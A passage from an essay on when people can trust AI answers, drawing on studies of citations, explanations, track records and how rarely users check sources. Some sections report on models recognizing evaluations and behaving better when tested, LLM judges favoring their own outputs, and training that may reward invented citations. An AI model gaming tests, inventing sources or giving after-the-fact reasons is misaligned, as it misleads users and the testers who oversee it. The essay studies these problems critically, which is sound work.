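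Humphreys's point was about knowledge as well as harm. A doctor who says that the heart is in the abdomen loses credibility about everything else, because no one with medical training could make that mistake. This inference is weaker for language models, which can make blunders that no lawyer would make and still be right about notice periods more often than most lawyers. So a gross error is a strong reason to look for others like it, but it doesn't cancel the evidence from 10,000 correct answers. Durán similarly objects that Humphreys's standard seems to demand more certainty than any theory of knowledge can offer.

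### When a model recognizes the test

A track record also predicts how a system will perform in ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way when no one is testing it. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The results accurately measured the cars' emissions during tests but did not predict their emissions on the road.

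AI models can also recognize tests, even without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the same measure as the face classifier, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will earn a better record than its behavior in real use justifies.

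A model might take more care when a question resembles a test, even though the resemblance can't improve its knowledge of housing law. Suppose an assistant is wrong 1% of the time when it looks up the statute and 15% of the time when it doesn't. If it looks up the statute for 90% of the questions that resemble a test, its error rate on the test will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%. If it does so for only half of ordinary questions, its error rate in use will be 8%. Nobody seems to have shown a gap of this size for factual questions. A more familiar problem is that test questions and answers end up in training data, so a model can recall an answer it would otherwise have got wrong.

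Developers can reduce both problems by having experts check the answers in a random sample of real past conversations, with users' permission. The model can't treat these questions differently, because they were not tests when people asked them.

### Claims that nobody can score yet

All of these methods need someone who knows the right answer, and nobody knows it for many of the claims people would most like AI to make. When BenevolentAI's system suggested baricitinib, no one could have known whether the suggestion was right. The same is true of a forecast for 2050 or a guess about what a newly discovered enzyme does.

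When people can't yet check a claim, they usually rely on the system's record on similar claims that have since been checked. That record overrepresents claims that can be checked quickly. A system may have got most of 500 one-month forecasts right, but none of its 20-year forecasts will have come due, and long-range forecasting may require different skills. Researchers can partly get around this by giving a model only information from before a certain date and asking what happened later, but they have to make sure its training data didn't contain the outcome.

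Agreement among models can't fill the gap because models share many errors. Models can also be biased when they grade one another. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people judged equally good. A record based on such grades could improve even if the work didn't.

Trust in this kind of claim has to come mainly from the other indicators on Durán's list. There was a known mechanism by which baricitinib might work, and other doctors could criticize it. That was enough to justify testing the drug, which is a much smaller step than believing it works.

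### Decisions and understanding

How good a record has to be depends on what people will do with the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry says only that the share of true beliefs must be well above half. Schmidt and Blatt's *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) argues that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. An assistant that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to tell the tenant which office to call, but not to tell her she can ignore an eviction notice.

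They also argue that reliability depends on who is using the system. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may take this as certain, while an engineer who knows the robot's weaknesses will look again and so end up with fewer false beliefs from the same output. A developer's published error rate therefore describes only part of the process that forms the tenant's beliefs.

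Some decisions require more than true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly accept machine learning on reliabilist grounds, but that high-stakes uses also need moral justification. This must come from a "wrapper" of human processes around the outputs. Suppose the letting agency's scoring program correctly predicts 97% of the time whether an applicant will pay the rent. The tenant may still be entitled to hear why the agency rejected her, to correct a mistake on her form and to have a person reconsider the decision. A reliabilist can accept this, because Goldman's theory is about what to believe, not how a landlord should treat people.

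Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries about what happens to people who rely on answers they don't understand. Hila accepts that we need reliable sources, since nobody can check more than a fraction of what they believe, but holds that someone in each field has to understand the reasons behind its claims. Hila argues that language models only pass on what people have already established, and that if people stop learning the reasons because the answers are usually right, fewer people will be able to correct the models' mistakes.

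AI systems have now proved new theorems, so the claim that models only pass on established knowledge is out of date. Hila's worry about people still applies outside mathematics, including to track records. To score the assistant's answers about notice periods, somebody has to read the statutes, spot when a legislature amends them and work out which leases they cover. If housing lawyers came to rely on the assistant for this work, testers would be comparing its answers with its own earlier ones, so its record would look perfect.

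## Which kinds of justification do people manage to check?

Somebody has to examine a source, an explanation or a track record before it can protect people from a wrong answer. Some checks aren't possible yet, such as scoring a forecast for 2050. Others require access and skill that most users lack. Researchers, for example, can test whether a document influenced a model's answer, but most users can't. People also skip easy checks, and few open the links in an answer even though almost anyone can.

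| What someone checks | Who can do it | Cost per claim | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation correctness | Anyone who can find and understand the source | Under a minute for a short article, much longer for a statute | The source supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and whether the model used it |
| Citation faithfulness | People who control which documents the model receives | Several runs of the model with edited documents | The document supports the claim and influenced it | Whether the document is right |
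| Soundness of the stated reasons | People who know the subject | Minutes to days | The reasons support the claim | Whether the model used them, and what it left out |
| Explanation faithfulness | Researchers, or users in a crude way | A few runs of the model, or hours of work on its internals | The stated reason made a difference | Other influences, and whether the claim is true |
| Agreement | Anyone | Seconds | These sources don't contradict each other | Errors they share |
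| Track record | Testers who know the right answers | High for the first test, then almost nothing | Similar answers are usually right | Whether this one is |
| Formal proof | A computer, plus an expert to read the statement | Computer time and the expert's time | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether it means what people think |

A reader can check whether a citation is correct just by reading the source, but checking whether it is faithful, meaning that the model relied on that source for its claim, requires experiments on the model.

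Many users don't make this distinction. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached an answer. Kim and colleagues point out that even developers find it extremely hard to judge whether an explanation is faithful, especially without access to the model's internals.

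### What each check would take the tenant

Asking a second assistant would take the tenant half a minute. Opening the cited statute and finding "60 days" might take five minutes. She would then have to confirm that the text is in force, that it covers her kind of lease and that no city rule overrides it. That could take her an hour, and she might still get it wrong, whereas a housing lawyer would know where to look.

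If an AI assistant gives a tenant reasons for its answer about a notice period, she can confirm some of them from memory, such as how long she has rented the flat. She still has to read the statute to check whether longer tenancies require longer notice.

To test faithfulness, she could paste a copy of the statute with a different figure into a new conversation and ask again. This test takes a few minutes, but it can't show what produced the original answer she got.

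A tenant can't measure the assistant's track record alone. Suppose a tenants' association pays a lawyer $200 an hour to check 300 of the assistant's answers, at ten minutes each. The check would take 50 hours and cost $10,000, or ten cents per tenant if 100,000 tenants use the result. If each tenant read the statute for ten minutes instead, they would spend nearly 17,000 hours in total, because every reader has to repeat the work. They can all use the same test result until the assistant or the law changes.

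### How often people open sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links to sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They also clicked on ordinary search results less often on these pages than on pages without a summary (8% of visits against 15%) and more often stopped browsing altogether (26% against 16%).

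The 1% figure is probably a little low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and retrieved the summaries some weeks after the searches. Many searches also don't need checking. Someone who wants to know a film's length can reasonably read the summary and close the page.

When asked, people report more checking. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The journalism site iMEdD Lab gives the figure as 4% of respondents across 27 markets. Both figures probably describe the same answers, since about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of 10% is about 4%. People may overstate how often they check.

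People often don't open the links in an answer, even when their task is to judge it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

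People don't always click a link to check a claim. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyzes logs from tools that write research reports. The click rate was 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality. If people clicked mainly because they doubted a claim, the lower-rated reports should have had the higher click rate. Researchers probably open many links because they want to read the papers.

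People behaved very differently in *Show me the evidence* (2026), in which 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about eight claims. Two documents were one click away in the same window. 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. But this was a paid fact-checking exercise, with up to five minutes for each claim. The experiment shows that people will read evidence under good conditions, but not how much of the difference from Google came from the convenient layout and how much from the task.

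### Trusting citations without opening them

An unopened citation can still affect what people believe. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested this as follows:

1. Each of 303 participants put ten questions of their own to a chatbot that used GPT-4.
2. The answers came with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.
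3. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer, from 1 to 10.

People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust further. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and merely moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they chose which ones to check, so this is only a correlation. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or a strange address may have made them doubt it. When people checked random citations, the average rating was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Glancing at the address may therefore be enough to cancel the increase in ratings from an irrelevant citation.

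Ding and colleagues found even the relevant citations by running a web search on GPT-4's finished answers. These citations made people trust the answers more, although the sources could not have influenced what GPT-4 wrote.

How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant link between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 cited sources in more of its answers than Gemini 3 Pro (97.8% against 84.7%) but was right less often (85.0% against 93.7%). Six models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

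### Explanations, sources and contradictions

After their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
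|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but people still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

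One reason is that 189 of the 308 never clicked on a source. Even people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The links were real and relevant, so many people opened a useful page and stayed with the wrong answer. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to open a source.

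The best combination depends on how often the assistant is right. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would reach the right answer in 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% ≈ 69% of cases with sources alone, and in about 74% with sources and an explanation. An explanation can therefore improve people's answers overall while making them worse at noticing the assistant's mistakes.

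People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it had a contradictory explanation, though they usually still accepted it. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three contradictory explanations, differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

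### When an explanation makes checking easier

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This would account for many disappointing experimental results, because most explanations describe a conclusion without making it easier to check.

Mazes are an exception. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed 340 people mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and that route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

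In small and medium mazes, highlighting the suggested path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced these mistakes. Checking whether a colored line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving such a maze alone. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the line turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

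*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) applies a similar idea to data analysis. Users hover over a claim, such as one about how visitors move through a website, to see the steps and results behind it. In two crowdsourced experiments, people who saw this display with inconsistencies highlighted rated wrong claims as less accurate than did people who saw the program code or people who saw no explanation. The experiments did not test whether the display leads to better decisions in realistic work.

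Most answers can't be checked just by looking. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose science and mathematics problems that their participants, high-school graduates, could follow but not solve. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong. The figures for wrong answers in this table are approximate and are calculated from the other two columns.

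| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the chain of thought made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, so their conclusion that chains of thought persuade people without informing them seems too strong. A one-sided argument raised both rates, and only arguments on both sides clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But all these differences are small for groups of 25, and even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

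Better models may make mistakes harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition-style mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification, so the justification did not help them.

The researchers then used AI judges to compare seven models on five sets of questions. The most accurate models tended to give the least helpful justifications, mainly because the judges had more trouble catching those models' wrong answers. Training a model on people's preferences had a similar effect. In one case, using school mathematics problems, reading the model's justifications led the judges to reject 72% of the wrong answers they had initially accepted. After the preference training, that fell to 60%.

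New information helped, but rewording the justifications or adding statements of confidence didn't. For mathematics, it was enough to point out where the answer differed from the model's other attempts at the same problem.

### Seconds per claim

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how many more errors people miss when they check faster. They showed 162 people statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from three popular science articles. About 30% of the statements were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each statement, and a third saw an explanation by a second AI.

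| Aid | Seconds per check | Judgments that were right | All statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who used the AI explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong statements. Their overall score was still similar because most statements were true and they accepted most of them.

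The paragraphs saved time without this drawback, but people who used them also rejected more true statements. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, the full text may still be safest.

The experiment was a harsh test of AI checkers because the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The AI objected to only some of the wrong answers. The result shows how easily people trust an AI that argues for an answer when it is introduced as a checker. An AI told to look for mistakes might have helped them more.

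### A report with 200 claims

Suppose an analyst receives an AI-written report that makes 200 factual claims, 5% of them wrong. At 45.8 seconds each, checking them all would take about two and a half hours, and longer if the sources are harder to read than popular science articles. She decides to check 60 at random, which takes about 46 minutes. Her chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

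(The formula treats each claim as having a separate 5% chance of being wrong. If exactly 10 of the 200 are wrong, the chance is about 97%.)

On average she will find three errors, and seven will remain among the 140 claims she hasn't checked. From the sample she can tell that the report has mistakes and roughly how many, but not where the others are. If she finds none, she still can't conclude that the report has no errors, because if it had eight, a sample of 60 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

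A random sample is also a poor way to catch an error in one important claim. If the report's only error is in the sentence her decision depends on, she has a 70% chance of missing it. She should always check that sentence and use the sample to judge the rest.

These figures assume that she recognizes every error she looks at. If she misses 26% of them, as the people who had the full article did, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 90%. If she misses 60%, as those who relied on the AI's explanation did, it falls to about 70%.

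### Handing the check to someone else

Nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, as Marchal and colleagues note, so people depend on others for most of what they know. The analyst could hire an auditor, or ask an AI checker to compare all 200 claims with their sources.

Suppose the AI checker flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. It would flag 8 of the 10 errors and 19 of the 190 true claims. The analyst could read those 27 claims against their sources in about 21 minutes, less than half the time the random sample takes, and would find eight errors instead of three. Two errors would remain among the 173 claims the checker passed.

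AI checkers can be accurate enough to be a realistic option. In Zhu and colleagues' study, AI judges that saw the justification and could reason briefly before answering were right about 91% of the time, compared with 81% for students who saw it. An AI judge can redo a calculation by itself, but it needs access to the current text of a statute to check whether a legislature has amended it.

The analyst's plan depends on the checker's detection rate being 80%, so she needs some reason to believe that figure. She could read a random sample of the claims that the checker passed, but with only two errors among 173 claims, a sample of 60 would miss both 43% of the time. Planting errors is more efficient. She can alter 50 claims that she has already verified and count how many the checker flags. If it flags 40, its detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 69% and 91%. She should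 also include some unaltered claims, because otherwise a checker that flags everything would get a perfect score.

Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a model makes itself. A changed date directly contradicts the source, while a model's own error may be a subtle overstatement. The checker may also miss an error because it would make the same one, especially if it answers from memory. The analyst can reduce both problems by planting mistakes copied from past reports and giving the checker the sources.

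Her trust in the checker is then based on its track record with claims that she has compared with their sources herself. She still has to check some claims, but 50 carefully verified ones can support using the checker on many similar reports. She will have to repeat the test when the developer updates the checker or when she gives it a new kind of report.

The same approach could help the tenant. If the tenants' association published its test of the assistant, with the date, the questions and every error, she could see how well the assistant had answered questions about notice periods in her state. She would still have to decide whether to trust the association, but finding out who paid for the test and whether a housing lawyer marked the answers takes much less legal skill than reading the statute.

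## Which demands encourage reasons made up after the fact?

If the tenants' association published its test every year, the company that makes the assistant would want to do well on it. The company could improve the assistant's answers about leases or just train it on last year's questions. Most demands of an AI system can likewise be met either honestly or with a shortcut.

The easiest way to meet a demand for sources or reasons is to finish the answer and then add something that supports it. The easiest way to meet a demand for coherence is to leave out whatever conflicts with the answer, such as a city rule that sets a different notice period. A demand for a track record doesn't require reasons, so it gives nobody a motive to invent them. But it rewards picking flattering tests and avoiding hard questions. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. If its developer runs ten tests of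 100 questions each, the best score will be about 94% on average by luck alone, and the developer can publish only that one. Or suppose the assistant gets 97% of easy questions right and 62% of hard ones, which make up a fifth of the total. If it declined every hard question, its record would rise from 90% to 97% with no improvement in its answers.

These are only guesses about incentives, and people or models may not respond to those incentives. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people respond to demands for reasons, and computer scientists have recently begun running comparable experiments on models.

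### Reasons people invent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

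In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled how often students gave the expected answer (here, Tide), from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

People also reported influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups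 were applying a general theory about what moves readers, and that those who had read the description had not observed its effect in their own minds. Claude may have produced its textbook account of how it added 36 and 59 in a similar way.

The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons. Someone who said she named Tide because she liked the box may have been partly right, with the word pair adding just enough influence to make her name it over another brand. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly.

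Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual invented reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Their explanations for the wrong photograph were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for photographs they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had. Others described the woman they had originally picked, so explanations sometimes included part of the real reason.

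Choice blindness is the failure to notice that an option you chose has been swapped for another. People who miss a swap don't always defend the wrong option. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62% of the responses from people who missed a swap kept to their original preference, and 20% implied a significant change.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) doubt that people are blind to the swaps at all. They ran a computer version with color photographs and eight swaps for each of 41 participants. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and correctly identified 84% after the researchers explained the trick. Their pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even if they said nothing. The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with faces, where participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported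 at the time.

Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway. This is reassuring about how well people know their own choices, but not about asking for reasons, since being asked led these people to give reasons they knew were not theirs.

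People can also explain their choices well. In Morris, Carlson and colleagues' *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), participants made 100 choices between imaginary rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size and traffic noise, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers worked out each feature's real weight from the choices. The correlation between reported and real weights averaged 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study about films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned money for accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did.

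That last result is hard to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people get their own reasons right only by applying a general theory, since the observers could have applied the same theory. But it fits their prediction that reports will be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and seems a plausible cause. The features of the homes were on the screen, and everyone regards size as a reason to rent a home, whereas nobody regards being on the right as a reason to prefer a stocking. Explanations given afterwards are therefore least reliable about the influences a critic would most want to hear about, as when the models followed planted hints without mentioning them.

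### Expecting to be questioned

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested whether people reason better when they know they will have to justify themselves. The study asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their views in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half did so afterwards.

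The researchers scored how complex the thoughts were. A thought that only called capital punishment barbaric got the lowest score. One that weighed the victim's point of view against the criminal's, and said when each should count, scored much higher.

The results supported three predictions. People who knew their listener's views shifted their own views towards them. People who didn't know their listener's views, and who wrote before taking a position, thought in more complex and self-critical ways. People who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

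All the participants who would have to defend their views knew this from the start, so advance warning alone did not make them self-critical. They also had to think before committing themselves. The third result also bears on coherence, because Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that thoughts written after a commitment would be more consistent and less complex. People who have to justify a settled view seem to make it more consistent by dropping the considerations against it.

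In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when having to answer for a judgment reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. People who learn only after a decision that they must justify it tend to defend it. Careful thinking is most likely when people know beforehand that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know and who will judge how they reached their conclusion. These conditions are hard to meet, and Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He added that for accountability to help, people also need to respect their audience.

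Much of this research was done before psychologists routinely registered their predictions in advance or repeated one another's experiments on a large scale. So the broad contrast between thinking before and after a commitment deserves more confidence than the exact list of conditions.

Employees usually know what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* finds that accountability can lead managers to emphasize information that is acceptable to the people they answer to over the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department is likely to favor numbers and the creative department empathy. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes a related dilemma for managers, who have to decide how far to judge people by their methods and how far by their results. They can end up punishing a sensible decision that had bad luck if they judge by results,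 or rewarding good paperwork if they judge by methods.

A language model in training is more like the employee than the participant facing a stranger, because graders score a huge number of its answers and the scores contain a lot of information about what the graders like.

### What a training reward can detect

Late in training, developers have a model write answers. They then have the answers scored and adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people, a program, or a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Answers that look the same to the scorer get the same score, even if the model produced them in very different ways.

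Suppose an answer with a citation earns 1 point and an answer without one earns 0. Graders open one source in ten, and if it doesn't exist, the answer scores −5. An invented citation then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average, so training favors inventing a citation over leaving it out. The score for a caught invention would have to be below −9 for training to favor leaving it out. But no penalty for nonexistent sources would prevent a model from answering "60 days" from memory and then attaching a real statute that agrees, because that citation passes every time a grader opens it.

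The same problem arises with explanations. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model which sees only the generated text cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from reasons made up after the fact.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs that training has this effect. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi asked 12 versions of open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the rest had been trained further to be useful assistants. Among the further-trained models, 34% of answers to the plain question contained an invented citation. This rose to 45% when the prompt asked for a long answer and to 74% when it asked for at least two citations,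 so the request for citations had an effect beyond making the answers longer.

Three of the four base models tested, counting one added later, invented fewer citations when asked for them. But base models hardly cited anything, so this is weak evidence about their honesty. The percentages may also be too high, because an AI judge decided which citations were invented. In a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, about a fifth of the citations the judge had labeled invented were real.

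The results are consistent with rewards teaching models to invent sources, but also with other explanations. A model that has learned to follow instructions may produce two citations because the prompt asked for two. Most of the rise had also already appeared by the end of the first stage of further training, in which models imitate example answers and receive no scores for their own. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require changing the reward during training.

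The study did show that a careless grader would mostly reward the number of citations. A simple program that scored only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the sources existed, scored the further-trained model's answer higher than the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance.

### Changing the reward

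A few experiments have varied what models are rewarded for. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), models trained only for correct answers wrote longer responses that included more of the right facts, but their citations quickly got worse. Models trained only for good citations cited better on questions that needed long answers, but included fewer of the right facts. Models therefore respond to a reward for citations, but rewarding only citations can make their answers less accurate.

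*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a cleaner comparison between two training runs of a model that writes research reports. The runs started from the same partly trained model and differed only in whether they rewarded citations. The citation reward did not improve the reports overall, with an average score on four sets of tasks of 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Neither study measured whether a cited document had influenced the answer. Khan and Bhuyan measured something close to this and found no clear improvement, but their search agents were trained with rewards that ignored citations.

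*Why2Speak* (2026) reports an attempt to reward a model directly for faithful reasoning. The reward was higher when disturbing the written reasoning changed what the model did, a test in line with McCain's account of the basing relation. It did not make the reasoning measurably more faithful than a reward for accuracy alone. One explanation is that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text said. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length would distinguish this from dependence on the content, but the reward included no such control. Results also varied more between training runs with the same reward and different random starting points than between rewards, so a single successful run would be weak evidence that a reward works.

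According to the survey on reward modeling, researchers also tried worked examples in the prompt, extra training and direct changes to a model's internal activity, but each brought only small gains that did not carry over to other tests. More generally, rewarding a model for how its stated reasoning looks can make that reasoning diverge from what the model does.

### Choosing the evidence first

The accountability experiments suggest putting the evidence before the commitment. A system can enforce this order for citations:

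1. The model selects the passages that bear on the question.
2. Software removes everything else from the model's input.
3. The model writes its answer from those passages and cites them.

Requiring the model to select passages before it writes prevents it from writing an answer and then looking for a source to support it. What the model learned in training can still influence the answer, and the model may select a passage because it matches an answer it was already likely to give. A drawback of selecting first is that if the model picks a state's general rule and leaves out a city's exception, the exception isn't available when it writes the answer.

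### Rewarding a source for its effect

*SelfCite* (2025) takes a more direct approach, which rewards a citation according to what happens when the cited text disappears. The method compares the probability of the model's statement in two conditions:

reward = log p(statement | only the cited text) − log p(statement | everything except the cited text)

The reward is high if the cited text is enough to produce the statement and the model is much less likely to produce it without that text. Here are some invented figures for "60 days":

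| Situation | Probability with only the statute | Probability without the statute | Reward for citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the statute | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| The model already knows the rule | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| A leaflet in the input gives the same rule | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The second row shows the method's advantage over a check for support, which would give the citation a full score even though the model hardly needed the statute. The third row shows a weakness. The statute is sufficient by itself, but removing it changes almost nothing because the leaflet also states the rule. If the model cites both documents, the reward is high again, since removing both leaves it without the rule.

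The method also has a drawback for readers. If the model can already produce the rule without the statute, it gains almost nothing by citing it, but the tenant still needs the statute to check the answer. An assistant could solve this by giving two lists, one of sources that affected the answer and one of sources that support it. The method adds modest computation during training, because developers only have to recalculate the statement's probability with different parts of the input removed. But the experience with *Why2Speak* is a reason to test afterwards whether the trained model depends on the documents' content.

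### Answers without a source

Models are under less pressure to invent sources if "I know this from training" and "I don't know" are acceptable answers. In one of Naboulsi's conditions, the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across all 12 models. Naboulsi also describes a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which models sometimes reached the right answer to difficult science problems by an invalid shortcut, such as starting from a candidate answer and working backwards. When prompts discouraged shortcuts and allowed the models to give up, the share of problems on which they gave up rose from 0% to 27.3%.

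Some useful answers and real citations also disappear. How many depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0, a model that is right with probability c should answer only if c − 3(1 − c) > 0, or c > 75%. A model following this rule would withhold an answer with a 70% chance of being right, even from a tenant who would have been glad to have it.

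"I know this from training" is also a claim about where an answer came from, so a model can get it wrong. The statement would be most useful if developers checked it by removing the retrieved documents and seeing whether the answer stayed the same. Even when it is true, the tenant learns only that the assistant used no document, and she still has to find the statute herself.

### Writing the prediction down

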